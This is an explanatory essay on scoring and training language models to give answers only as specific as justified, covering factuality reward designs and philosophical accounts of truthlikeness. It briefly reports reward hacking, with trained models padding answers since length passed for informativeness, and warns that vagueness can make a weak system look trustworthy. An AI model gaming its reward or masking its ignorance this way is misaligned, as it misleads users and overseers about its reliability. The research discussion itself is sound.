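Gemma, the largest model, benefited least. Its score on dates rose, but cutting its original answers to the year would have raised it almost twice as high, and its score on places fell slightly. The researchers also tested it on four kinds of GRANOLA-EQ question absent from its training, such as who owns a company or wrote a book. Training raised accuracy on these from 25% to 36%. The researchers then compared the trained and untrained models' answers, ranking correct answers above abstentions, abstentions above errors, and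 more specific correct answers above less specific ones. The untrained model won 47% of the comparisons and the trained model only 14%. In 916 of the untrained model's 1,103 wins, training had replaced an abstention with a wrong answer.

Ellinger and Groh suspect that requiring agreement among only 16 of 20 answers led Gemma to answer too often. On separate development questions, Gemma's date targets had an average utility of 0.26 under this rule and 0.36 when all 20 answers had to agree. They did not retrain Gemma with the stricter rule.

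Dates and places have standard levels of detail, but most subjects don't. Two annotators compared 200 pairs of answers from tests on other subjects, judging which answer in each pair was more specific. They agreed on only 68% of pairs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna matched the final labels, which the annotators set after resolving their disagreements, on 73.5%. A reward for detail on open-ended questions would be subject to the same uncertainty.

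Ellinger and Groh also entered generic answers, such as "an author", in the comparisons. These won more often than they lost against every model, trained or untrained, because they were nearly always true and the models were often wrong. The comparison preferred the more specific answer only when both were correct. A reward based only on this ranking could therefore teach a model with patchy knowledge to say "an author", so the size of the extra reward for a more specific correct answer also matters.

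### Making one claim at a time less specific

A long answer can be mostly right but too specific on one point. In 2023, Google's chatbot Bard claimed in a demonstration that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. The telescope had taken such pictures, but the first ones date from almost two decades earlier. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) uses this case to motivate selective abstraction, a method that edits an answer after the model has written it.

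The model first splits its answer into atomic claims and states its confidence in each. For every claim with confidence below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of less and less specific versions, ending with no claim at all, and states its confidence in those too. The method keeps the most specific version above the threshold. Finally, the model combines the resulting claims into a new text. "Amelia Earhart was born on July 24, 1897" might become "Amelia Earhart was born in 1897", while the claim that she was an American aviator stays the same.

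To measure how much information survives, Goren and colleagues remove the subject from a claim and estimate how many things of the same type fit the rest. If $N$ is the number of things of that type and $k$ is the number that fit, the claim's information is

$$I=1-\frac{\log k}{\log N}$$

Dividing inf by its largest possible value, as in Ellinger and Groh's score, gives a scale from 0 for "is a person" to 1 for a description that fits only one person. Wikidata, a public database of facts, lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. On this scale, "born in London" scores 0.39 and "born in England" scores 0.28.

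Goren and colleagues tested the method on GPT-5.2 and four open models, using biographies and questions on 38 subjects. They plotted the share of wrong claims against the share of information retained at each threshold, and summarized the results by the area under the curve, where lower is better. Compared with deleting uncertain claims, selective abstraction reduced this area by an average of 21% for biographies and 13% for the questions. The reduction for GPT-5.2's biographies was 36%.

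Another comparison method let the model rewrite each uncertain claim freely, without a series of versions to choose from. Selective abstraction beat this method by only 7% and 8% on average, and did very slightly worse on one model's biographies. Its advantage over deleting uncertain claims therefore comes mostly from rewriting them, and less from choosing from an ordered series.

The method depends on the model's own confidence, so it leaves a false claim unchanged when that confidence is high. It can also hide how little the model knows. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026), which presents a similar way of controlling the detail of each claim, warns that someone could use such methods to make a weak system look trustworthy just by making its answers vague. It recommends reporting the share of claims that are supported, along with how much detail an answer keeps and how much of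 that detail is supported.

### Using informativeness as a reward

Researchers have also trained models directly on scores of this kind. In *InFact*, Cohen, Biswas and de Melo (2025) arranged the correct answers to each question in levels, with the most informative at level 1. A correct answer at level $j$ scored $1/\sqrt{j}$, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. Before using this reward, they trained each model to replace its correct answers with more informative ones and its wrong answers with "I don't know".

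The researchers used the reward for reinforcement learning only on their smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B. Its accuracy on GRANOLA-EQ rose from 45% to 52%, and its informativeness, on that dataset's own scale, rose from 37.5 to 52.4. For larger models, they used the reward to rank pairs of answers and trained the models to prefer the higher-ranked one. Llama 3.1 8B also improved on both measures. When it answered questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, it was right 70% of the time, up from 54% before training. But it also declined to answer some questions, so the share of all questions it got right fell from 54% to 47%.

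The reward depends on an answer's place in the list, not on how specific it is. In the birth-date example, with the day at level 1, the year at level 2 and the century at level 3, the year has an expected reward of 0.54 and the century 0.56, so the model should name the century. Adding the month and the decade as levels lowers these figures to 0.42 and 0.43, but the century still has the higher expected reward. A reward can therefore be larger for more specific correct answers and still be too small to justify the added risk of error.

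Cohen and colleagues also found possible reward hacking. They examined 200 mistakes by their trained models, and in 13% of them the answer was much longer than the original model's. They suspected that the models had learned to treat length as a sign of informativeness.

The clearest comparison with a pass/fail reward comes from image recognition. *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification* (Angheben, Berasi and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a model that takes images and text, to name birds in photographs and tested it on flowers, food and pets. A language model classified each answer as exact, slightly too broad ("warbler" for a golden-winged warbler), generic ("dog" for a Samoyed), an abstention or wrong. Wrong answers always earned 0.

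| Reward | Exact or finer | Slightly broad | Generic | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.5% | 4.3% | 39.4% | 15.4% |
| 1 for exact only | 56.8% | 5.0% | 16.2% | 21.5% |
| Also 0.75 for slightly broad | 67.5% | 5.6% | 10.4% | 16.4% |
| Also 0.5 for generic | 64.7% | 5.1% | 17.7% | 12.6% |
| Also 0.25 for abstaining | 65.3% | 6.7% | 11.5% | 16.5% |
| 1 for matching the best of ten attempts | 69.0% | 5.1% | 10.7% | 15.2% |

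Rewarding only exact names made the model guess, and its error rate rose by six percentage points. Giving partial reward for broader true answers led to fewer errors and more exact answers. Some of the smaller differences may be noise. For example, the error rate rose from 12.6% to 16.5% when a reward of 0.25 was added for abstentions, even though the trained model never abstained.

The last row shows the reward that Angheben and colleagues recommend. The model tries each picture ten times, and every answer at least as specific as its best attempt earns 1. A generic answer therefore earns full marks when the model can do no better. But if a single attempt hits on the exact name by luck, a true but generic answer to the same picture earns no more than an error. On harder tests, which required naming car and aircraft models, this reward raised the error rate from 8.1% to 14.5%, and the exact-only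 reward raised it to 16.7%.

Training may not produce the right behavior even if the reward favors it. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a small neural network mazes with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal or 0.4 for walking to a nearby safe square. Every maze was solvable, so the best policy was to solve them. Trained with GRPO, the algorithm used in many of the factuality experiments, the network soon went to the safe square every time. In further tests with a related algorithm, any safe-square reward of 0.3 or more had the same effect, and a reward of 0.1 made the network stop using the safe square.

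The network fails at first because it seldom reaches the goal, so the safe square earns more on average. Once it almost always chooses that square, it rarely tries for the goal and has almost nothing from which to learn. Arora and colleagues replaced the average reward with

$$(1-c)\log p_S+c\log(1-p_E)$$

where $p_S$ is the probability of success, $p_E$ is the probability of error and $c$ is the value of the fallback. The first term falls without limit as success becomes rare, so training keeps pushing the network to try. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, where the fallback was "I don't know", a language model trained this way with $c=0.8$ made errors on 8.9% of attempts, compared with 79.1% under an ordinary pass/fail reward. Its success rate was only 3.1 percentage points lower.

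Arora and colleagues studied abstention and other fallbacks, not coarse answers, so extending the trap to answers like "the twentieth century" is an inference. Like the safe square, such an answer is easy to get right and earns some reward. The comparison is imperfect because practice can teach a network to solve mazes but can't, by itself, teach a model a birthday it has never seen. Still, a model that learns to answer with the century for obscure people might do the same for people whose birthdays it knows.

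### Who sets the prior, the penalty and the value?

Ellinger and Groh's score starts from a prior range of 1,000 years. That range suits a question about someone the reader knows nothing about, but a reader asking about a living politician already knows the century. Giving the century would score 0 with a prior of 100 years and 0.30 with a prior of 10,000, while giving the year would score 0.44 and 0.61. A developer who uses one long prior for every question will reward models for telling readers what they already know.

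The error penalty matters more in the birth-date example. The year has the highest expected score for penalties up to about 3.4 points. Above that, the century does, and above about 18 points the model should say nothing. At 9 points, the penalty that Kalai and colleagues attach to a 90% confidence threshold, the model should name the century even though it is 90% sure of the year. Rewarding informative answers changes the penalty at which a model switches to vaguer ones, but a high enough penalty still makes it switch.

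Informativeness also differs from usefulness. By Goren and colleagues' measure, any fact that fits 100 of the people in Wikidata scores 0.72, whether it concerns a major prize or attendance at a village school. How useful a date is depends on what the reader needs it for. Someone filling in a passport application needs the exact day, while someone wondering whether two composers could have met may need only the decade. Ellinger and Groh acknowledge that their utility ignores such differences. There is some evidence that the lost detail often doesn't matter much. When Goren and colleagues had people and language models compare edited answers with the originals, the judges generally preferred the edited ones, although the strength of the preference varied with the model that wrote the answers.

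### 1880 and 1780

Einstein was born in 1879. Ellinger and Groh's utility gives both "1880" and "1780" a score of −1, and gives "the nineteenth century" 0.18. Levi's formula also gives the two wrong years the same score, because they are equally specific and both false.

A model whose probabilities reflect its uncertainty can avoid some of this by giving a range, but only if the scoring accepts one. Suppose a model assigns a probability of one half each to 1879 and 1880 as the year Einstein was born. The two years fall in different decades, so the most precise standard level that covers both is "the late nineteenth century", which scores 0.27. The range "1879 or 1880" would score 0.49 by the same formula. However, Ellinger and Groh's program can't evaluate such alternatives, and the utility gives −1 to any answer the program can't evaluate.

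Accepting ranges would not help a model that is confident and wrong. Suppose a model's answers to the question during training are "1880", "1850" and "1780". All three score −1, so GRPO does not shift the model from 1780 towards 1880.

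## How have philosophers defined closeness to the truth?

If the correct year is 1879, subtraction is enough to rank 1880 above 1780. It is hard to use subtraction to compare answers that also differ in how specific they are, such as "1880", "1879 or 1880" and "the nineteenth century", but a reward has to put all of them in one order.

In philosophy, the logical problem of truthlikeness is to define what makes one claim closer than another to a known truth. Niiniluoto (2021), in *Approaching probabilistic laws*, distinguishes it from the epistemic problem of estimating closeness when the truth is unknown. A grader with a reference answer faces the logical problem.

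The problem of defining closeness to the truth arose in the philosophy of science. Popper thought that even our best theories are probably false, but that science still makes progress. Both can be true only if some false theories are closer to the truth than others. The lessons for training are inferences from the definitions of the philosophers discussed here, none of whom was designing rewards for language models.

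The usual test case is a toy weather report in which the weather is hot or cold, rainy or dry, and windy or still. Suppose it is hot, rainy and windy. "Cold, rainy and windy" then contains one error and "cold, dry and still" contains three, so a reasonable score should rank the first higher.

### Popper's true and false consequences

In 1963 Popper proposed comparing everything that follows from two claims. Claim A is closer to the truth than claim B if A has every true consequence that B has, has no false consequence that B lacks, and has at least one more true consequence or one fewer false one.

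This works well for true answers because they have only true consequences, and a more informative answer has more of them. "Hot and rainy" therefore ranks above "hot", which ranks above the empty answer "hot or cold", although all three would get the same pass/fail label.

Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved in 1974 that, by Popper's definition, no false claim is closer to the truth than any other. Oddie and Cevolani (2022) give a short proof in *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails*. They show that replacing one false claim with another can't add true consequences without also adding false ones, or remove false consequences without also removing true ones.

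Let A and B be false claims, and let $f$ be a false consequence of A. Suppose A has a true consequence $a$ that B lacks. Then "$a$ and $f$" also follows from A, and it is false because $f$ is false. It can't follow from B, since $a$ would then follow from B too. So A has a false consequence that B lacks, and A isn't closer to the truth than B.

Now suppose that B has a false consequence $g$ that A lacks. The statement "either not $f$, or $g$" is true, because $f$ is false, and it follows from B, because $g$ does. It can't follow from A, because A implies $f$, and $f$ and the statement together imply $g$, which A doesn't imply. So B has a true consequence that A lacks, and again A isn't closer to the truth than B.

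The weather example illustrates both halves. The better answer, "cold, rainy and windy", implies the truth "rainy", which the worse answer, "cold, dry and still", does not. But the better answer then also implies the falsehood "cold and rainy", which the worse answer does not. The worse answer implies the falsehood "dry", and therefore also the truth "hot or dry", which the better answer contradicts.

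Counting the consequences instead doesn't help. If logically equivalent statements count as one, the three features allow 256 different statements. An answer that settles all three features implies 128 of them. Whether it has one, two or three errors, 64 of those are true and 64 are false.

If Popper's definition were used as a reward, a model would gain nothing by changing its answer from 1780 to 1880. No false answer could rank above an empty truth like "hot or cold", because every false answer has at least one false consequence and an empty truth has none.

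### Child's play

Popper was tempted to ignore false consequences and compare only true ones. False claims can then differ in closeness to the truth, but one is closer than another exactly when it is logically stronger. If a false claim A has all the true consequences of another false claim B, then A implies "either B, or the whole truth", since that is a true consequence of B. But A is false, so it rules out the whole truth and must imply B.

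Anyone can therefore improve a false claim by adding something to it, however silly. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, "there are nine planets, and all of them are made of green cheese" counts as closer to the truth than "there are nine planets". Philosophers call this the child's play objection. In the weather example, "cold" has 8 true consequences, "cold and dry" has 32, and "cold, dry and still" has 64. A model rewarded this way would learn to add invented details once it has probably made a mistake.

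The trouble comes from considering only whether a claim is true and how much it says. Levi's formula does the same, though he did not offer it as a definition of truthlikeness. With $q=0.8$ and sixteen possible numbers of planets, "between 10 and 15" scores −0.3 and "15" scores higher, at −0.05, even though 15 is the number in that range farthest from the truth.

### Counting only the claims that matter

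Both halves of the Tichý-Miller proof depend on artificial consequences, such as "cold and rainy", which is counted as a falsehood in addition to "cold". One remedy is to keep Popper's idea but count only relevant consequences. Programs that split an answer into atomic claims do something similar when they extract "born in Warsaw" and leave out "born in Warsaw or on the moon".

The simplest version, which Cevolani, Crupi and Festa published in 2011, counts only the basic features that an answer settles. If it gets $t$ of $n$ features right and $f$ wrong, its truthlikeness is

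$$\frac{t-\varphi f}{n}$$

where $\varphi$ sets the weight of an error. With $\varphi=1$, "hot and rainy" scores 2/3, "cold, rainy and windy" scores 1/3 and "cold, dry and still" scores −1. False answers now differ in the right direction, and adding a false feature always lowers the score.

As a training signal, this would give a model one point for each true claim, deduct $\varphi$ points for each false one and give nothing for silence. The model should therefore state a feature if its credence is above $\varphi/(1+\varphi)$, which is 75% when $\varphi=3$. Kalai and colleagues also deduct 3 points for an error when the threshold is 75%.

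The formula doesn't work well for answers that give alternatives. "Hot or rainy" rules out two of the eight states, but it scores 0, the same as "hot or cold", because it settles neither feature. "Cold, dry or still" also scores 0, although it is false and rules out only the true state. A reward of this kind would give a model nothing for saying "1879 or 1880".

*A partial consequence account of truthlikeness* (Cevolani and Festa, 2018) solves this by letting an answer partially support a feature. If a true feature holds in a share $m$ of the states the answer allows, it contributes $2m-1$, and the score is the average contribution over all features. "Hot or rainy" allows six states. Four of them are hot, four are rainy and three are windy, so the contributions are 1/3, 1/3 and 0, and the score is 0.22. "Cold, dry or still" scores −0.14. Answers that only list features keep their previous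 scores, with $\varphi=1$.

Gerhard Schurz and Paul Weingartner kept a wider range of consequences, including alternatives such as "hot or dry", and discarded only the redundant ones. Their account correctly ranks "hot and dry" above "dry", and "dry" above "cold and dry". The original version never ranked a falsehood above a truth, even a truth with no content. In 2010 they added numerical weights, which remove this restriction and give more specific truths higher scores. For instance, "hot or dry" gets 1/6, and the weaker "hot, dry or windy" gets 1/9.

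The weights assume that an answer has finitely many relevant consequences. That is a safe assumption for three kinds of weather but not for a scientific theory. All of these accounts also depend on which features count as basic, a problem they share with the accounts based on similarity.

### Averaging the errors

Tichý and the philosopher Risto Hilpinen independently started from states of the world instead of consequences. Every answer allows some of the eight states. "Hot" allows four, which differ from the true state in 0, 1, 1 and 2 features. The difficulty is combining those four numbers into one.

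Hilpinen judged an answer by two of the states it allows, the one closest to the truth and the one furthest from it. One answer is closer to the truth than another if it does at least as well on both and better on at least one. This rule leaves many pairs unranked, and it never ranks a falsehood above a truth, because a true answer always allows a state with no errors. Averaging the two distances ranks every pair but ignores the states in between. If there are eight planets, "7, 8, 9 or 20" and "8, 18, 19 or 20" would tie, because the closest number in each is 8 and the furthest is 20.

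Tichý, followed by Graham Oddie, took the average over all the states that an answer allows. The table gives these averages and two versions of Ilkka Niiniluoto's rival measure, min-sum. A lower number means that the answer is closer to the truth, which is "hot, rainy and windy".

| Answer | True? | Errors in the states it allows | Average | Min-sum, unweighted | Min-sum, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
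| Hot, rainy and windy | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hot and rainy | Yes | 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Hot | Yes | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 1.0 | 2 | 0.15 |
| Hot, rainy and still | No | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Hot or rainy | Yes | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1.17 | 3.5 | 0.26 |
| Hot and dry | No | 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.41 |
| Hot or cold | Yes | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 1.5 | 6 | 0.44 |
| Cold | No | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 0.59 |
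| Cold, dry and windy | No | 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Cold and dry | No | 2, 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0.78 |
| Cold, dry and still | No | 3 | 3.0 | 3 | 1.00 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy prints average errors of 1.3 for "hot" and 1.7 for "cold", but its own totals of 4 and 8 errors, each over four states, give averages of 1.0 and 2.0. The mistake affects its argument, because it uses "hot" as an example of a true statement that is further from the truth than a false one. With the corrected average, "hot" ties with the false statement "hot, rainy and still". That false statement is, however, closer to the truth than the true statement "hot or rainy".

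Averaging is the same measure as Cevolani and Festa's. Both can be computed from a grid with a row for each state that an answer allows, a column for each feature, and a tick wherever the state has the feature right. Tichý and Oddie count the ticks by row, while Cevolani and Festa count them by column. With three features, Cevolani and Festa's score is 1 minus two thirds of the average number of errors. They found the match surprising because their account began with a claim's consequences and Tichý and Oddie's began with similarity between worlds.

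For an answer that only lists features, averaging amounts to scoring each true claim +1, each omission 0 and each false claim −1, which is TruthRL's reward applied claim by claim. A model would gain by stating every feature it thinks more likely than not. An account based on similarity adds something new only for answers with alternatives, ranges or quantities. For example, if the correct year is 1879, the average distance is 1 year for "1880", half a year for "1879 or 1880" and 99 years for "1780".

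### When a vaguer truth scores better

Averaging has the awkward result that a weaker true answer can count as closer to the truth than a stronger one. "Hot or dry" allows six states with nine errors between them, an average of 1.5. The weaker answer "hot, dry or windy" also allows "cold, rainy and windy", which has only one error, so the average falls to 1.43.

*On Quantifying Semantic Information* (D'Alfonso, 2011) counts how often a true statement scores worse than a less informative one that it implies. There are 2,187 pairs of true statements about the three features in which the first implies the second, counting a statement as implying itself. In 366 of them, the first statement scores worse. A model trained on the average could thus gain by adding "or windy" to an answer that was already correct, and its reader would know less.

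One defence is that more specific truths may not always be closer to the truth. The Encyclopedia uses the number of planets, which is eight, and considers the false answers "between 10 and 20", "between 11 and 20" and so on up to "20". Each answer is more specific than the last and further from the truth. Putting "8 or" in front of each one makes it true, and these true answers also become more specific. The argument is that it would be odd if they got steadily closer to the truth while the false answers got steadily further away.

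The averages only partly support this. The average distance rises from 6.4 for "8, or between 10 and 20" to 8.4 for "8, or between 17 and 20", but drops to 6.0 for "8 or 20". That last answer also seems useful, since a reader has only one wrong number left to eliminate.

Oddie gave averaging a stronger defence by proposing three general principles, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in *The compatibility of the approaches*. First, if all the states an answer allows are equally far from the truth, the answer is that far away too. Second, replacing one of those states with one closer to the truth never makes the answer worse. Third, the effect of such a replacement depends only on how far the old and new states are from the truth and how many states the answer allows. Averaging, with or without different weights for the states, is the only rule that satisfies all three.

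### Niiniluoto's compromise

Niiniluoto wanted more specific truths to always score better. His measure combines the distance from the truth to the closest state an answer allows with the sum of the distances to all the states it allows. Every extra wrong state increases the sum, so a true answer can't score better by becoming vaguer.

Simply averaging the two numbers gives absurd results. "Cold" has a minimum of 1 and a sum of 8, so it scores 4.5. "Cold, dry and still", which is wrong about everything, has a minimum and a sum of 3, so it scores 3 and counts as closer to the truth. (The Encyclopedia gives these figures in its table but states the reverse in its text.) This is the child's play problem again, because adding two more false claims improves a false answer's score.

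The sum can reach 12 while the minimum can't exceed 3, so the sum dominates. Niiniluoto's actual formula puts both on a scale from 0 to 1 before weighting them. Kuipers, in *A coherent trio of, distance and size based, measures*, gives it as

$$d=\gamma\,d_{\min}+\gamma'\,\frac{\text{sum for the states the answer allows}}{\text{sum for all states}}$$

where $d_{\min}$ is the share of features wrong in the closest state. D'Alfonso uses weights of 0.89 and 0.44. "Cold" then scores $0.89\times\frac13+0.44\times\frac{8}{12}=0.59$, and the answer with three errors scores 1.00. Most of the repair comes from the change of scale, since even equal weights of 0.5 would give 0.50 and 0.63.

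With these weights, the distance of a fully specific answer equals its share of wrong features (0.33, 0.67 and 1.00 in the table). Kuipers sees no other reason for choosing them. He calls the way the formula favors specific truths ingenious but "somewhat ad hoc", and objects that it adds a distance to a ratio of sums, which is a different kind of quantity.

Min-sum also violates the principle about equally distant states. Suppose someone says that exactly two of "hot", "rainy" and "windy" are right. This answer allows three states with one error each and scores 0.41, though each of those states alone scores 0.33. Niiniluoto accepts this because the broader answer is less informative. D'Alfonso replies that ruling out one of several equally wrong states gives no more information about the true one.

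The weights would have a large effect on a trained model. Suppose a model is certain that it is hot and rainy but unsure whether it is windy. "Hot and rainy" has a distance of 0.04 from the truth whether or not it is windy. Adding "windy" changes the distance to 0 if the model is right and 0.33 if it is wrong, so the addition reduces the expected distance only if the model's credence in "windy" is above 89%. Under averaging, any credence above 50% is enough.

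But the weighted measure doesn't always favor cautious answers. If the model is certain only that the weather is hot, adding "rainy" reduces the expected distance only when its credence in rain is above 70%. If it has no information, naming one feature by coin toss gives an expected distance of 0.37, compared with 0.44 for saying "hot or cold". A model trained this way would guess when it had no information and leave out the last detail of an answer when it was sure of the rest, which is nearly the opposite of what a reader would want.

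### Truthlikeness as a measure of information

Some philosophers have used closeness to the truth to measure information. By Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measure, a contradiction carries the most information. In 2004 Luciano Floridi proposed a theory in which the amount of information depends on how well a statement fits the facts. As D'Alfonso describes it, the deviation $f$ of a false statement is minus the share of its claims that are false. For a true statement, $f$ is the share of possible states that it allows, except that the complete truth gets 0. Informativeness is $1-f^2$. Floridi set $f$ at −1 for contradictions and 1 for tautologies, so both have an informativeness of 0.

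"Hot and rainy" is compatible with two of the eight possible states and scores 0.94. "Hot, rainy and still" scores 0.89 even though one of its three claims is false, well above the 0.75 for the true answer "hot".

Scores from the two rules don't compare well. D'Alfonso imagines four features, A to D, that are all present. "A and B, but neither C nor D" is half wrong, so it scores 0.75. "A and B, or B and C, or C and D" is true and allows half of the sixteen possible states, so it scores 0.75 too, though it seems more informative than the first statement. The rule for false statements also works only for plain lists of claims.

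D'Alfonso's own measure covers every consistent statement. It values each state that an answer allows by its share of correct features, repeats the highest value until there are eight values, and averages them. For "hot", the values are 1/3, 2/3, 2/3 and five 1s, which gives a score of 0.83. The near miss "hot, rainy and still" scores 0.67, more than the weak truth "hot, rainy or windy" at 0.63. Among true statements, more specific ones always score higher, and the measure meets all but one of thirteen conditions that Niiniluoto listed for an account of truthlikeness.

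This measure would still make a poor reward. "Cold" and "hot or cold" both score 0.5, so a model that guessed the temperature instead of answering "hot or cold" would lose nothing if wrong and gain 0.33 if right. Niiniluoto's conditions concern how a measure ranks answers when the truth is known, and they don't require it to discourage guessing.

### May a detailed falsehood beat a safe truth?

The accounts disagree most sharply over whether a false answer can be closer to the truth than a true one. Averaging often allows this. "1850" misses Einstein's birth by 29 years, whereas the years of the nineteenth century are on average 33 years from 1879, so the false year ranks above the true century. Under Niiniluoto's weights, a nearly correct false answer ranks above only the least informative true ones. In the weather example, "hot, rainy and still" ranks above "hot or cold" but below "hot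 or rainy". On Popper's and Hilpinen's accounts, a false answer is never closer to the truth than a true one.

The main argument for counting some falsehoods as closer to the truth than some truths comes from science. Newton's theory is strictly false, so if no falsehood could be closer to the truth than a truth, the theory would be no closer than "either it is raining or it isn't". The argument also applies to everyday answers. If the weather will be hot, rainy and windy, a traveler who hears "hot, rainy and still" will pack the right clothes except for a windproof jacket, while one who hears "hot or rainy" won't know what to pack. Yaniv and Foster's participants often preferred a narrow range that just missed the true value, and they seem to have reasoned similarly.

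The argument against is that people draw further conclusions from what they are told. Everything that follows from a true answer is true, so a reader can safely combine it with other facts. Someone told that Einstein was born in the nineteenth century knows which hundred years of records to search. Someone told "1850" will look in the wrong register and may conclude that the record is lost. The average distance of 29 years doesn't reflect this harm, because it measures only how wrong the answer is.

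Tichý defended averaging by comparing an answer that leaves several alternatives open to a lottery ticket. A person who trusts the answer must pick one alternative blindly, and the average shows how well they can expect to do. D'Alfonso develops this idea using expected utility. Niiniluoto rejected Tichý's argument as a confusion between how close a claim is to the truth and how safely one can act on it. His objection is fair as philosophy, but a reward for a chatbot has to account for what readers do with its answers. Tichý's comparison applies well to readers who must act at once but poorly to those who can wait and find out more.

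The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that averaging can't both rank some falsehoods above some truths and guarantee that more specific truths are better. If more specific truths are always closer, dropping the nearest wrong state from a true answer must lower the answer's average distance from the truth, so that state must be further away than the average of any true answer. A false answer allows only wrong states, so its average can't be lower than the distance of the nearest one. Every falsehood therefore ranks below every truth.

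The extreme case treats all errors as equally large. If every wrong state is at a distance of 1, then "hot and rainy" has an average distance of 0.5, "hot" has 0.75 and every false answer has 1. More specific truths are then always better and all false answers are equally bad, much as under rewards for informativeness that treat 1880 and 1780 alike.

In 2007 Zwart and Franssen used Arrow's theorem, a result about voting, to argue that no real compromise exists between accounts based on content and accounts based on similarity. According to the Encyclopedia, their definitions of the two camps are too narrow, since they exclude both Popper's original account and Tichý's. Niiniluoto's measure combines the advantages of both kinds of account but does not satisfy Oddie's principles.

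A developer can choose a middle ground by adjusting the weight $\varphi$ in the formula. A near miss with two true features and one false one scores $(2-\varphi)/3$. This is higher than the score for the bare truth "hot" if $\varphi$ is below 1, and higher than the score for silence if $\varphi$ is below 2. Training with a higher $\varphi$ would shift a model from full, confident answers with some mistakes to short, safe ones.

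A reward can also rank errors by size without scoring any of them above a truth, as Hilpinen's account does for the errors it ranks. "1880" would then score more than "1780" and less than "the nineteenth century". That is enough to reward a confidently wrong model for moving closer to the truth. Such a reward need not encourage guessing, either. Under Ellinger and Groh's utility, the expected score in the birth-date example is −0.40 for naming the day and 0.39 for naming the year. If the right year with the wrong day scored 0 instead of −1, the expected score for naming the day would rise to 0.20, still less than for naming the year. Naming the day would have the higher expected score only if such a near miss earned more than about 0.31, well above the 0.18 that the utility gives for correctly naming the century.

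## Does closeness to the truth depend on how a question is described?

Suppose a car travels 20 miles on a gallon of fuel. One chatbot gives the figure as 12 miles per gallon and another gives it as 30. The first answer is off by 8 and the second by 10, so the first seems closer to the truth. But people also measure fuel use in gallons per 100 miles, and on that scale the true figure is 5. The first answer becomes 8.3, an error of 3.3, and the second becomes 3.3, an error of 1.7, so the second seems closer.

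Changing the scale affects which of these two false answers is nearer to the truth, even though the same answers remain true. A reward for nearness could favor either one, depending on the scale its designer happened to choose.

The problem is fairly limited when the answer is a single quantity. Switching between these two scales can reverse the order of two answers only if they fall on opposite sides of the truth, so "15" is closer than "12" on both. Many conversions never change the order. Changing miles to kilometers multiplies every error by the same number, and on any ordinary calendar 1880 is closer to 1879 than 1780 is.

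Scoring the ratio of the answer to the truth also removes the conflict over the car. "12" is off by a factor of 1.67 and "30" by a factor of 1.5, whether the question asks for the figure or its reciprocal. But ratios don't suit every quantity. The year 1780 is only 5% below 1879, and that percentage would change on a calendar that started from a different year.

### Minnesotan and arizonan weather

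David Miller raised the general problem in 1974, as an objection to Tichý's proposal to count errors. In the toy weather report, the truth is "hot, rainy and windy". Miller invented two more weather words. Weather is "minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. A speaker can describe the same eight states with "hot", "minnesotan" and "arizonan" as with "hot", "rainy" and "windy". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives these definitions.

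| Answer in ordinary terms | Errors | The same answer in Miller's terms | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy and windy (the truth) | 0 | Hot, minnesotan and arizonan | 0 |
| Cold, rainy and windy | 1 | Cold, not minnesotan, not arizonan | 3 |
| Cold, dry and windy | 2 | Cold, minnesotan, not arizonan | 2 |
| Cold, dry and still | 3 | Cold, minnesotan and arizonan | 1 |

"Cold, rainy and windy" and "cold, dry and still" swap error counts, which changes any measure built on those counts. In ordinary terms, "cold and dry" averages 2.5 errors and "cold" averages 2.0, so a reward based on the average would discourage a model from adding "dry". In Miller's terms, "cold and dry" becomes "cold and minnesotan", which averages 1.5 errors, while "cold" stays at 2.0. The same reward would then encourage the model to add "dry", even though "dry" is false.

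Miller's vocabulary and the ordinary one can each be defined in terms of the other. Someone who grew up with Miller's words could define "rainy" as "hot if and only if minnesotan", and "windy" as "hot if and only if arizonan". So logic alone gives no reason to dismiss "minnesotan" as an artificial word put together from "hot" and "rainy", or to treat either set of words as the basic one.

### Closer on both numbers, then further on both

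Miller extended the argument to quantities in 1975. Popper later illustrated it with a simple numerical example, which *Resolution of the Miller-Popper paradox* (Eyre, 2023) sets out in full. Two theories predict the quantities $x$ and $y$, but we can also describe the same predictions with two other quantities, $p=y-2x$ and $q=2y-3x$.

| | $x$ | $y$ | $p$ | $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
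| Theory A | 0.15 | 1.225 | 0.925 | 2 |
| Theory B | 0.10 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

Theory B is closer to the truth on both $x$ and $y$, while theory A is closer on both $p$ and $q$. The two pairs contain the same information, since $x=q-2p$ and $y=2q-3p$.

The order reverses because theory A's errors offset each other. Its $x$ is too high by 0.15 and its $y$ by 0.225. In $p$ these combine to $0.225-0.30$, an error of −0.075, and in $q$ they cancel completely. Theory B is exactly right about $y$, so nothing offsets its error in $x$, which doubles in $p$ and triples in $q$.

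Miller concluded that no false theory can be closer to the truth than another. Popper was confident that physics wasn't "tottering", though he wrote that one might be tempted to say it was. But he had no general solution to the problem.

Popper thought that such a reversal was always possible with two or more quantities. Fitelson (2011), in *Accuracy, Language Dependence and Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, claims only that it is possible in many cases. The weaker claim is safer, because if theory A's errors in $x$ and $y$ were both double theory B's, its errors in $p$ and $q$ would also be double B's, as would its errors in any other pair of quantities related to $x$ and $y$ by a linear formula.

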